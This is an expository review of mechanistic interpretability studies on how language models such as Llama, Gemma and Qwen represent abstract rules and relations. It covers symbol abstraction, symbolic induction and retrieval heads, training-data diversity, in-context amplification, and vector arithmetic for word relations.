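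### A design that came first

Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first stage from the abstractor, a transformer variant that Altabaa and colleagues designed to learn relations. Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen helped design the abstractor and also worked on the study of Llama.

In an ordinary attention head, position *i* gathers information computed from the words it attends to. In the abstractor, it gathers vectors that have nothing to do with the words. If *s*ⱼ is the learned vector that belongs to position *j*, the output is

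$$h_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, s_j$$

The attention weights *A*ᵢⱼ still depend on the words, because they come from comparing queries with keys. Suppose the third item of a line puts all its weight on the earlier item that matches it. The output is then *s*₁ for both "lamp river lamp" and "stone piano stone", and *s*₂ for "lamp river river". The output depends only on which items match, so it doesn't identify the word.

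On this account, a symbol abstraction head is an ordinary head that came close to the same design through training. Its value and output matrices keep a word's position in the line and drop most other information about the word. Nobody built this into Llama, but Yang and colleagues point out that the transformer architecture makes it easy to learn. The product of a query and a key already measures similarity, and a head can match on one kind of information while copying another. Li and Webb later found heads with some of the same signatures in small transformers they trained from scratch.

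Unlike the abstractor, an ordinary head can pass on the identity of a word, so researchers have to measure how much of that information it passes on. The hypothesis started from a design and made specific predictions about positions, layers and contents, any of which could have failed. The drawback of this approach was that the tests looked only for heads that fit the three stages, so they could have missed another way of reaching the same answer.

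### Separating the role from the word

The main test uses two pairs of prompts. The "abstract" pair changes the rule but keeps the answer, and the "token" pair keeps the rule but swaps the query's two words.

With the abstract pair, the account predicts that patching a head from either of the first two stages will lead to "fork", but through different steps. Patching a symbol abstraction head at the last words of the complete lines should mark "lamp" and "stone" as B. The symbolic induction heads would then copy that mark to the caret, and the retrieval heads would look up "fork". Patching a symbolic induction head at the caret should leave the A marks in the lines but change the predicted symbol to B, which should also lead to "fork". Patching a retrieval head should have an effect only with the token pair.

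Yang and colleagues first patched everything a layer added at one position. The abstract pair had an effect in early layers at the last words of the complete lines, and in middle layers at the final caret. The token pair also had its effect at the final caret, but in later layers. So at the final caret, the middle layers represent the role of the missing word and later layers represent the word itself. This is strong evidence for the order of the stages, because simply copying "cloud" to the caret would not require representing its role there first.

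Single heads had smaller effects. The best symbol abstraction heads scored about half a logit, the best symbolic induction heads about one, and the best retrieval heads slightly more. A shift of half a logit changes the answer only if the top two answers were already less than half a logit apart, so no single head in this model determines the answer.

With 5,120 heads, some will score above zero by chance. The first version of the paper simply studied the attention and contents of the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind. For the June version, Yang and colleagues estimated how high scores could get if patching had no effect. They took the gap between the two answers' logits with and without the patch, swapped the two values at random in half the cases, and repeated this 5,000 times. A head counted only if its score passed a threshold that the highest chance score across all heads would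 exceed less than 5% of the time. With a 5% error rate for each head separately, about 250 heads could have passed by chance. The scores for the three kinds of head were largely unrelated, so the groups hardly overlap.

### What the heads read and write

The heads also attended where the account predicts. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' attention over 1,378 prompts for each rule. From the third word of a line, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB. From the final caret, symbolic induction heads attended to the last word of each complete line, and retrieval heads attended to whichever query word was the answer. The pattern for the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads was clearer in the second complete line than in the first.

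The average weights were only roughly 0.2 to 0.3, though, even in the predicted places. Much of the remaining attention may have gone to the marker at the beginning of the text, which the charts leave out, since induction heads attend to the first token when they have nothing to copy.

Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to find out what the heads take from those places. The table gives the correlation with each predicted pattern, role first and word second. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit. The symbolic induction heads have no entries for queries and keys because the researchers tested their queries and keys with the four-item rules instead.

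| | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | | | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the account best. Their queries reflect the role and hardly reflect the word, while their values and outputs reflect the word. These heads therefore take in a role and output the word that fills it. The outputs of the other two groups reflect the role, as the account predicts.

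The keys of the symbol abstraction heads are harder to explain, because they fit the role pattern better than the word pattern even though, according to the account, these heads compare words. This may be because Yang and colleagues measured the keys at the first two words of a line. The first word is always the A and the second is always the B, so a key that recorded only the word's place would also seem to follow its role. A key can hold information about both the word and its place, and the smaller part about the word may be enough to produce a match. The values have the same ambiguity, but this is not a problem for the account, in which they carry the place.

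The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the words. To test whether they also encode the role separately from the word, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell A from B. The training and test prompts had no tokens in common, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning particular words. Its accuracy was 98.6% on the outputs of symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% on those of symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. Some part of each output therefore marks the role in the same way even for words that weren't in the training prompts.

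The June version also compares prompts the model got right with prompts it got wrong. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads fitted the role pattern less well on errors (0.49, against 0.63 on correct answers). For the symbol abstraction heads, the drop was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.47. Both differences are statistically significant, but much of the role pattern remains when the model fails. On many errors, the model may mark the complete lines correctly and then go wrong when it predicts the missing role or looks up the word.

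### Removing the heads

When Yang and colleagues ablated the top-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for each of the three groups. In the control run, they had to remove almost every head to get the same result. The June version doubles the number of prompts to 40 and adds a run that removes heads at random. This is a fairer comparison because a random selection includes some important heads. Random removal was also much less damaging than removing the top-scoring heads.

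Yang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of head are necessary and sufficient for the task. "Sufficient" refers only to the patching results. They did not test whether these heads could do the task with everything else removed.

### Two kinds of head that were already known

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that ordinary induction heads might also handle abstract patterns, so symbolic induction heads could have been the same heads. To check, Yang and colleagues measured prefix matching for every head in the model on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. Across all heads, prefix matching had almost no correlation with the symbolic induction score (0.13 in the first version of their paper and 0.11 in the June version).

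Both figures mean that a head's score on one test barely predicts its score on the other. A few heads could still do both jobs, since most of the 5,120 heads do neither and a few exceptions would hardly change the correlation. But if symbolic induction were just a side effect of ordinary induction, the same heads should score highest on both tests, and the correlation would be much higher.

The comparison with function vectors, by contrast, found a strong correlation. A function vector is built from the outputs of certain heads, and adding it to a model makes the model perform a task without any examples. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to remove the rule, so a line might read "lamp river stone". They then replace one head's output at the final position with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much of the right answer's lost probability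 this restores. In the June version, this measure correlated at 0.86 with the score for symbolic induction (0.82 in the first version). Yang and colleagues conclude that the two tests identify essentially the same heads.

This supports the claim that the heads carry a role. The average comes from prompts with different words, so the words largely cancel out, and a head can restore the answer only through something the prompts have in common. However, the correlation is less surprising than it looks, because Yang and colleagues computed both measures at the same position on the same ABA and ABB problems, and both give high scores to heads that carry the rule. The correlation doesn't show that these heads also produce the function vector for a task such as naming capitals. The individual effects were also small, with even the best head restoring less than one percentage point of probability.

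The researchers then took the function-vector measure at the last word of each complete line instead of at the final caret. There it was related to the symbol abstraction score (0.47) but not to the symbolic induction score (0.06). They suggest that the symbol abstraction heads work out the rule separately for each example, and the symbolic induction heads then combine the results at the end of the prompt.

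### Other models

The June version covers 13 models from four families, ranging from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. With ten examples in the prompt, all nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect on ABA and ABB. Each of the nine had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order of layers.

Smaller models seem to rely on fewer heads, each with a larger effect. The best symbolic induction head scored about 7 logits in Llama-3.1 8B and just over 1 in the 70B model, while the best retrieval heads scored roughly 7.5 and 2, respectively. One head can be enough to reverse the 8B model's answer. The 70B model probably spreads each stage over more heads, which makes it harder to find them all by patching one at a time.

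The four GPT-2 models were the exception. They did poorly on the task and had very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mechanism and the ability occur together, and suggest the mechanism appears only when a model or its training data is large enough. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has 2 billion.

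GPT-2 is also hard to explain on this account. All four models had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, and the best of them scored about 2 to 5 logits. If symbolic induction heads copy marks made by symbol abstraction heads, it is unclear what these heads were copying. The marks may come from many weak heads that the search missed, or from MLPs. A head may also be able to pass the symbolic induction test without the first stage. The test changes a head's output, not its input, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

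### Letter strings and word pairs

ABA involves only sameness, so Yang and colleagues also tried two tasks that require other relations. One was a simple letter-string problem. Under the successor rule, the last letter moves forward in the alphabet, so [i j k] becomes [i j l]. Under the predecessor rule, the first letter moves back, so [j k l] becomes [i k l]. Both results begin with "i" and end with "l", but "i" is unchanged under the successor rule and changed under the predecessor rule. The researchers could therefore swap the relation while keeping those letters the same, as they did with the abstract pair for ABA. Given two examples, Llama-3.1 70B got all three letters right on 99.2% of successor problems and 82.0% of predecessor problems.

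Yang and colleagues found significant heads of all three kinds, again mostly in early, middle and late layers respectively. But the three stages can't produce the whole answer. If the query is [w x y] under the successor rule, the answer is [w x z], and the prompt may not contain a "z" to retrieve. The MLPs affected the answer mainly after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the retrieval heads fetch "y" and the MLPs then apply the successor relation to turn it into "z".

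The other task used synonyms and antonyms. In one prompt, "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave" come before "lazy", and the answer is "idle". In the paired prompt, "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave" come before "energetic", and the answer is again "idle". The researchers built the problems from 46 sets of words that GPT-4 generated and they checked by hand. An answer counted as right if the correct word had a higher logit than the one word that the wrong relation would give, so guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.1 70B was right on 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the antonym problems.

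The evidence for the first stage is weaker on this task. The best symbol abstraction heads scored only about 0.06 for antonyms and 0.14 for synonyms, which is well below the half logit for ABA. (Where a word had several tokens, the researchers used log probabilities instead of logits, so the scales differ slightly.) The heads also changed with the relation. The next table shows how well a head's score for one relation predicts its score for the other relation in the same task:

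| | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The −0.63 is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the account. Heads that pushed the answer in the predicted direction when researchers changed synonyms to antonyms tended to push it the wrong way for the reverse change, and vice versa. A head that carried the relation between two words should affect the answer as predicted in both cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same general strategy for all three tasks but that some heads specialise in particular relations. For word pairs, a safer conclusion is that they found heads with the right effects in roughly the right layers. The scores don't show that the model converts "poor" and "brave" into a common role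 as it does with "lamp" and "stone".

### How symbolic is the mechanism?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because it has two properties of symbols in a computer program. The representation of a role stays the same whatever word fills it, and the model uses the role as a pointer to a word stored elsewhere, as a program uses a variable's name to look up its value. The evidence for the pointer is good, since the role reaches the final caret before the word does, and the retrieval heads take in the role and output the word.

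The claim that a role looks the same for every word is only partly true, because the symbol abstraction heads' outputs still depend somewhat on the words. Yang and colleagues accepted this in February, when they wrote that the model more likely implements "an approximate version" of the three stages. In June they left open whether models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them, and cited the probe as evidence of cleaner roles within the outputs. They also note that people reason less reliably about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same, so human symbols may be approximate too. This reasonably defends the comparison with people, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism is symbolic, because human reasoning might not be strictly symbolic either.

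Replacing a representation with an average is another way to test whether it depends on particular words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with a model that writes out its reasoning, on problems where the same actions appeared under different names. Vectors averaged across the names gave higher accuracy than the same vectors in shuffled order, so they held usable information about the actions apart from their names. But the model kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector replaced all the actions, so it could get much of the information it needed from other sources.

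Such a mechanism bears on a larger dispute about whether minds need innate machinery for symbols to reason abstractly, as Gary Marcus and others have argued. Yang and colleagues think their results are evidence against the machinery being innate, because a network can learn it, but support the idea that reasoning needs symbols of some kind. They regard reliable success on the ABA task as strong evidence of symbol processing, even without looking inside the model.

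Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from behaviour of this kind. They argue that networks now combine ideas, handle novelty and learn quickly in ways once taken as proof of symbols, so these abilities no longer show that human minds use symbols. In their view, symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while the processes that solve them can be subsymbolic, working on patterns of activity without discrete symbols. Webb is an author of both this paper and the Llama study. The two are compatible if "symbolic" in the Llama study describes what the heads accomplish together, and "subsymbolic" describes the vectors and weights that accomplish it. In that case, the evidence for symbols has to come from the patching and the similarity analysis, not from success on ABA.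 Griffiths and colleagues add that researchers still need an account of when one kind of system counts as implementing another.

The question may also not need a yes-or-no answer. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews evidence that language models encode much of their grammar almost discretely, and argues that they switch between symbol-like and graded processing as needed. This description would fit a vector that contains a role signal that is almost the same for every word, along with traces of the word itself.

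A and B may just be the first and second positions in the line, rather than roles. If so, the symbol abstraction heads would record which earlier position the last word matches, the symbolic induction heads would carry that position to the caret, and the retrieval heads would copy the word from the same position in the query. This procedure is still abstract, since it works for any words, and it still uses a pointer. But the pointer would refer to a position in the line, so the model wouldn't need a variable that could move between positions.

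Four-item rules could separate these readings. For example, "lamp lamp river river" follows AABB, and "lamp river stone river" follows ABCB. Both lines end in B, the second new word, but B first appears in third place under AABB and in second place under ABCB. A researcher could patch a symbolic induction head from an AABB run into an ABCB run. The answer should stay the same if the head carries the role, but switch to the third word of the query if it carries the place.

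## What makes these heads appear, in training and in the prompt?

The three groups of heads in Llama must have formed during training, since nobody designed them. The prompt matters too, because models complete ABA patterns more reliably after more examples, even though the examples don't change their weights. Li and Webb studied training by building small models from scratch and varying their data and architecture. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied the prompt by comparing the heads of three pretrained models after one, two, four and ten examples.

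### A model trained only on ABA and ABB

Li and Webb used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and started from random weights. Each training prompt had one complete example and the first two words of a query:

```
lamp  river  lamp     cloud  fork   →  cloud
lamp  river  river    cloud  fork   →  fork
```

The real prompts used four arbitrary tokens, drawn anew each time, and had no separators. Both rules came up equally often.

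The researchers looked for symbol abstraction heads using the same patching test as Yang and colleagues, and found three heads in the first layer that pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. As in Llama, these heads attended from the example's third word to the earlier word that matched it. Their outputs were similar whenever the rule was the same, regardless of the words. However, with one example and two rules, "this word is an A", "this word matches the first one" and "the rule is ABA" are always true together, so the heads could be encoding any of the three.

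The result helps explain why the pretrained GPT-2 models had so few of these heads. Yang and colleagues suggested that the models or their training data were too small. The data is the more likely reason, at least for this first stage, because the same architecture develops the heads when trained on the task itself.

### A rotation instead of a lookup

In Llama, symbolic induction heads bring the predicted role to the end of the prompt, and retrieval heads then fetch the word that fills it. Li and Webb's model instead applied the rule within the residual stream at the last position, that of "fork".

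The vector there contains "fork" from the start, and attention adds "cloud". The two words occupy separate subspaces, one for the A word and one for the B word. Only one part of the vector, the output subspace, determines the model's answer. As the vector passes through the layers, the model rotates it by an amount that depends on the rule, until the right word is in the output subspace. In a toy version in which ABB needs no rotation, the output subspace contains

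$$o = \cos\theta \cdot \text{fork} + \sin\theta \cdot \text{cloud}$$

where θ is 0° under ABB and 90° under ABA. Li and Webb don't give an equation like this, but they describe a nearly linear rotation that proceeds gradually from layer to layer.

As part of their evidence, they projected the activations from all layers onto a few shared dimensions and plotted them to follow a vector through the model. The vectors clustered by word in early layers, then moved along an arc and ended up sorted by the right answer.

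Linear probes located the change more precisely. Every query used the same two words, in either order. The researchers trained a probe on ABA prompts to detect whether one of them, say "cloud", was the answer, which under ABA is the same as detecting whether "cloud" is the A word. They then tested the probe on ABB prompts, where the A word is always wrong. They also trained on ABB and tested on ABA. In layers 0 to 4, the probes always tracked the word's role. The switch happened in layers 5 and 6, and from layer 7 on the probes always tracked the answer.

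The early result is less informative than it looks, because the last position belongs to the second query word and a probe can identify "cloud" as the A word just by detecting "fork" there. The late result would hold for any model that gets the answer right. The probes therefore show where the answer emerges, but not that a rotation produces it. The arc fits a rotation, but Li and Webb didn't intervene on it as they did on the heads.

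The task format may explain why the small model works without the other two kinds of head. Llama's prompts end in a caret, so the vector at the last position initially contains neither query word. In the small model, that vector already contains "fork", and the model only has to keep or replace it. The small model also gets just one example, so it has no results to combine.

Li and Webb suspect instead that the other heads need training on more rules, with more uncertainty about which rule applies. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a component that depends on such a condition, using prompts that pair sentences with made-up labels. In pretrained models, the heads that look up a label do so mainly after an early signal, which Gao and Gao call a gate, indicates that some label has occurred twice. Small transformers trained from scratch didn't develop this gate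 in any of six runs in which looking up the label always helped. In another set of five runs, the label was unpredictable unless labels repeated. The transformers learned the task in four of these runs and developed the gate in all four.

### Which training data produces the mechanism

To compare training conditions, Li and Webb measured how far each model relied on a representation of the rule that works for any words. They averaged the activations at the example's third word over many ABA prompts (*ê*_A) and over many ABB prompts (*ê*_B). In a new ABA prompt, they then exchanged one average for the other in every layer ℓ:

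$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. It rose with the diversity of the training data in four respects:

| What varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
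| Share of tokens tied to one role | all: about 0% | none: 98% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The model trained on 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. The experiment on roles varied the share of words that filled only one role in training. If "lamp" only ever appears as an A, a model can identify the rule as ABA from "lamp" at the end of the example, without comparing it to the other words. Models trained on such data still got nearly all ordinary test prompts right, but their flip rate fell as this share rose. A model can therefore give the right answers without the mechanism. The shortcut failed when the researchers swapped the words' roles at test time, but only in models with a small vocabulary. Models with a large vocabulary passed even when every word had filled only one role in training, perhaps because comparing words is easier to learn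 than the role of each of thousands of words.

The effect of the number of rules is harder to isolate because the ten rules were five words long, as in ABCBA, while the two rules were only three. The longer patterns may account for part of the difference.

Low diversity may also delay the mechanism rather than prevent it. Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate was still zero then, but it rose sharply after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads, took longer to reach 95% accuracy but had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb conclude that the larger model had room for a shortcut based on word statistics and the smaller one didn't, but they don't identify the shortcut. A low flip rate means only that exchanging the two averages doesn't switch the rule, so the model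 might still represent the rule in a way that depends on the words.

### Does it take a transformer?

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. Models with separate MLP weights for each position, or with a single matrix for queries, keys and values, still reached a flip rate of 100%. Replacing the product of query and key with a small network gave about 90%. Even a plain MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. They conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause.

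The MLP result is weaker evidence than the transformer result. A plain MLP has no separate vector for each word, so the researchers had to add the difference between the averages to its whole hidden state. The result shows that a single direction can switch the network from one rule to the other, but not that the network marks words with roles. Li and Webb say it is an open question how the MLP implements the mechanism.

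Li and Webb also drew the test words from the same vocabulary as the training words. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test, with symbols that never occurred in training. They proved that classical fully connected networks fail this test however much data they get, while a wide enough transformer passes given enough diverse data. The proof covers tasks whose answer is a number, such as +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". When the answer was itself a new symbol, large transformers failed even to copy it unless the researchers added a small shortcut to each head. Li and Webb's MLP uses the same embeddings at every position, so the theorem may not apply to it. Still, their finding that architecture matters little holds only for familiar words in new combinations.

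### Binding a word to its partner

Li and Webb tested whether the findings extend beyond identity rules by training models on prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". According to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), a language model solves such problems by giving an entity and its attribute the same abstract identifier, then looking up the attribute that shares the queried entity's identifier.

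The small transformers showed signs of this. When Li and Webb swapped the average vector for "first pair" with the one for "second pair" at the last word, the models switched to the other attribute in all cases. Two heads in the earliest layer carried the identifier, and a more scattered group, mostly in layers 3 to 5, retrieved the attribute. This is closer than the rotation to Llama's division between predicting a role and looking up its word.

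Data diversity mattered here too. The flip rate was 44% when each word could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute, and 23% with a vocabulary of five. An MLP again reached 100%. But with only two pairs, the identifier may just be "first" or "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that in nine pretrained models, retrieval by position worked well at the start and end of a list but was unreliable in the middle, where the models relied on two other mechanisms. A list of two has no middle, so this task can't show whether small models would develop those mechanisms too.

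### The same heads after one example and after ten

With one example, Wessel's pretrained models differ widely on ABA. Gemma 2-2B gets 17% right, Qwen 3-4B 27% and Llama 3.1-8B 60%. Gemma reaches 93% with four examples and 99% with ten. More examples could activate new heads, activate a missing stage, or strengthen the signal in heads that are already active.

Wessel repeated Yang and colleagues' patching tests at each number of examples and ranked the heads. The table shows how many of the five and ten highest-scoring heads stayed in that group at all four numbers of examples:

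| | Symbol abstraction (top 5 / top 10) | Symbolic induction (top 5 / top 10) | Retrieval (top 5 / top 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 / 5 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 7 |

Two random sets of five heads from Gemma's 208 would share only 0.12 heads on average, so the overlap is substantial, even in Qwen. All three stages were detectable after a single example.

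The scores of these heads mostly grew with more examples in the prompt. From one example to ten, Gemma's best symbolic induction head rose from 1.4 to 9.0 logits and its best retrieval head from 0.8 to 6.7. Its best symbol abstraction head rose from 0.5 to 2.1, but Wessel patched the symbol abstraction heads at the last word of every example. The patch therefore covered ten positions instead of one, which may explain part of that increase.

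Gemma's scores also grew on the letter-string problems. The leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as for ABA, but the leading symbol abstraction heads were different.

### Moving activations from a long prompt to a short one

Wessel tested whether the circuit would work if it received a stronger signal, since high scores after one example don't show this. The test, cross-shot patching, moves activations between prompts with different numbers of examples. The donor prompt might have ten ABA lines, ending with "stone piano stone", and then the query "cloud fork". The target prompt has only "stone piano stone" and the same query. Wessel copied the symbol abstraction heads' outputs at the last word of the example, and the other two groups' outputs at the final caret. For a target without examples, Wessel could patch only the other two groups, because the prompt has no complete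 line for the symbol abstraction heads to work on.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on ABA problems. "Other words" means the donor followed the same rule but shared no words with the target.

| Target | No patch | Abstraction only | Induction only | Induction, other words | Retrieval only | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 example | 16.5 | 19.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 |
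| Llama, 1 example | 59.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, 1 example | 27.0 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma, none | 1.0 | | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
| Llama, none | 2.5 | | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen, none | 0.0 | | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 |

Patching all groups has the largest effect, but this result is partly circular because the donor has the same query. Its retrieval heads already carry "cloud", so copying their outputs supplies the answer. Wessel correctly replies that patching the retrieval heads alone gives less than the full effect, but when the target has one example, these heads account for most of the effect in all three models.

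The column with other words is better evidence because a donor that never contained "cloud" can't supply it. The symbolic induction heads must transfer the rule, and the target's later layers must find the word. Using such a donor worked as well as using a matching one in Llama, partly worked in Gemma, and didn't work at all in Qwen without examples, although Qwen did better under ABB (from 2.5% to 26.5%).

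Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from 29 of Gemma's heads and added it to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, so the vector provides a rule that the retrieval heads still have to apply. Ablating the symbolic induction heads instead lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA and made no difference on ABB, as we would expect if the vector replaces what those heads normally compute. However, the vector had to be 25 times its natural size, because at its natural size it raised accuracy only to 2%. These experiments may therefore put the model into a state that no real prompt produces.

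### What would count against amplification

Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit already in the weights. A prompt can't add heads to a model, so the substantive claim is that the same heads perform the same function after one example as after ten, but with a weaker signal after one.

If so, the leading heads should keep getting stronger. In Qwen, the effect of the best symbolic induction head rose from 2.2 to 3.5 logits with the second example but fell to 1.7 with ten, while other heads moved up. Wessel sees this as a reordering among the leading heads, with the effect spread over more of them. Even so, the heads appear to divide the work differently in long prompts than in short ones.

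The scores also come only from prompts that the model answered correctly. Gemma answers only a minority correctly when given one example, and these may be the prompts on which the circuit happened to work. On the other prompts, the model may use a different process, which extra examples replace rather than amplify.

A component that switches on as examples are added would also be evidence against gradual growth, but Wessel found none between one and ten examples. However, the patching compares ABA with ABB, so it can't detect components that work the same way under both rules, which could include a gate like the one Gao and Gao found. Such a gate might also already be open after the first example, since every ABA or ABB line repeats a word.

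In its simplest form, amplification also means that each example contributes independently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found something close to this on tasks such as naming capitals. A function vector from several examples was nearly a weighted sum of the vectors from each example alone, with cosine similarity of at least 0.925. But the weights depended on the other examples, and when some examples were ambiguous, the heads shifted attention to the clear ones. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, cut the connections between examples in Gemma 2-2B. Accuracy held up fairly well on three tasks but fell below 60% of its normal level on capitalising words and naming capitals.

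Wessel's results suggest the same interaction on ABA. The line "stone piano stone" is identical in the donor and the target, but only the donor has nine lines before it. Copying just the symbol abstraction heads' outputs on that line from the donor to the target raised accuracy from 59.5% to 82% in Llama and from 27% to 57% in Qwen, but by only three points in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, earlier examples evidently change how the heads process a later one.

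### Learned, selected or assembled on the spot?

The two studies suggest that training produces the circuit and the prompt determines what it does. Li and Webb could control whether a role-tracking mechanism appeared by changing only the training data. In Wessel's models, the later stages can apply a rule from another prompt's activations even when their own prompt has no examples. Given the query "cloud fork", the model then predicts "cloud" if the activations come from an ABA prompt and "fork" if they come from an ABB prompt. The model assembles only the content while processing the prompt, meaning the marks on each line and the final prediction. In Llama and Qwen, this involves more than adding up separate examples.

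This account is weak because the studies overlap only on the symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb identify training conditions for those heads, but Wessel's best evidence concerns symbolic induction and retrieval heads, which the small models never developed. We don't yet know what makes those two groups form. Checkpoints saved while training a real language model could help. Gao and Gao examined OLMo-2 checkpoints for their label task and found that the model first learned to copy a repeated label, then to copy nothing by default, and finally to pick the label that fits the query. The one-billion-parameter version never reached the last step. The same analysis on ABA problems could show whether the three groups of heads form together or one after another.

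## How is a word relation carried to a new pair?

To complete "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", a model has to infer the relation "author of" from the first pair and apply it to *1984*. Researchers first studied how models apply a relation, mostly with prompts that state it, such as "The capital of France is". Lee and colleagues then studied analogies, in which the model also has to infer the relation.

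### Adding a relation as a vector

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) showed GPT-2 medium a question about the capital of Somalia with its answer, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They used the logit lens to find the top-ranked word for the vector at the last position in each of the model's 24 layers. It was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They describe the model as first bringing an argument, Poland, to the last position and then applying a function to it, something like "get the capital of". They saw the same sequence in models with up to 176 billion parameters.

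In GPT-2 medium, the switch usually happened when an MLP added its output to the residual stream. The output from the Poland prompt, which we can call *o*, also worked for other countries:

$$x_{\text{Poland}} + o \approx x_{\text{Warsaw}} \qquad x_{\text{China}} + o \approx x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

This resembles the old word-vector method, *c* − *a* + *b*, with *o* in place of *b* − *a*. To test whether *o* carries the relation by itself, Merullo and colleagues used a prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China", with nothing to indicate that the answer should be a capital. They replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with *o*. The right capital became the model's top answer 21.3% of the time, and its average rank rose from about tenth to third. A similar vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, but one for the past tense succeeded only 7.8% of the time.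 A single vector can therefore carry a relation to a new word, but often too weakly to make the right answer the model's top choice.

These MLPs mattered much less when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM, the largest model they tested. Accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to change "brown" to "Brown", but fell by only 17% when it could copy "brown". A search limited to attention heads would therefore miss much of the computation behind an analogy whose answer isn't in the prompt.

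The addition account also may not hold for relations in which several inputs share one answer, as in the Austen problem. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the two steps when they asked for a country's official language or a person's nationality. Adding a fixed vector *o* can't represent such a relation exactly, because if Argentina + *o* = Spanish and Mexico + *o* = Spanish, then Argentina = Mexico. "Author of" has the same problem, since *Persuasion* and *Emma* share the answer Jane Austen. An approximate sum might still be closest to the right name, but these results give little reason to expect that a model solves the Austen problem by addition alone.

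### Heads that fetch the argument

Merullo and colleagues suspected that attention heads copy "Poland" to the last position, but they didn't test this. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for such heads in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They used path patching to identify head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. From the last position, both heads attend mainly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more strongly they write its name into the residual stream (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). Lv and colleagues call this copying "argument passing".

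The layer-9 head passes the argument and also applies part of the function, since its value and output matrices can turn a country's vector into one that favours the capital. It is mostly active on prompts about countries. The layer-10 head is active on many tasks and seems to strengthen whatever answer is already emerging.

The MLPs then adjust the heads' contributions. Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs plus a constant vector. In layer 9, the MLP added 8% to the output of the country head and cancelled 64% of the output of another head, so it helps the country stand out largely by suppressing competing signals. In layer 10, the MLP's constant vector pushes the residual stream away from the country and towards the capital, and "Paris" overtakes "France". Applying the logit lens to the MLP's output alone doesn't reveal this, because that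 output is almost perpendicular to the vectors for both words.

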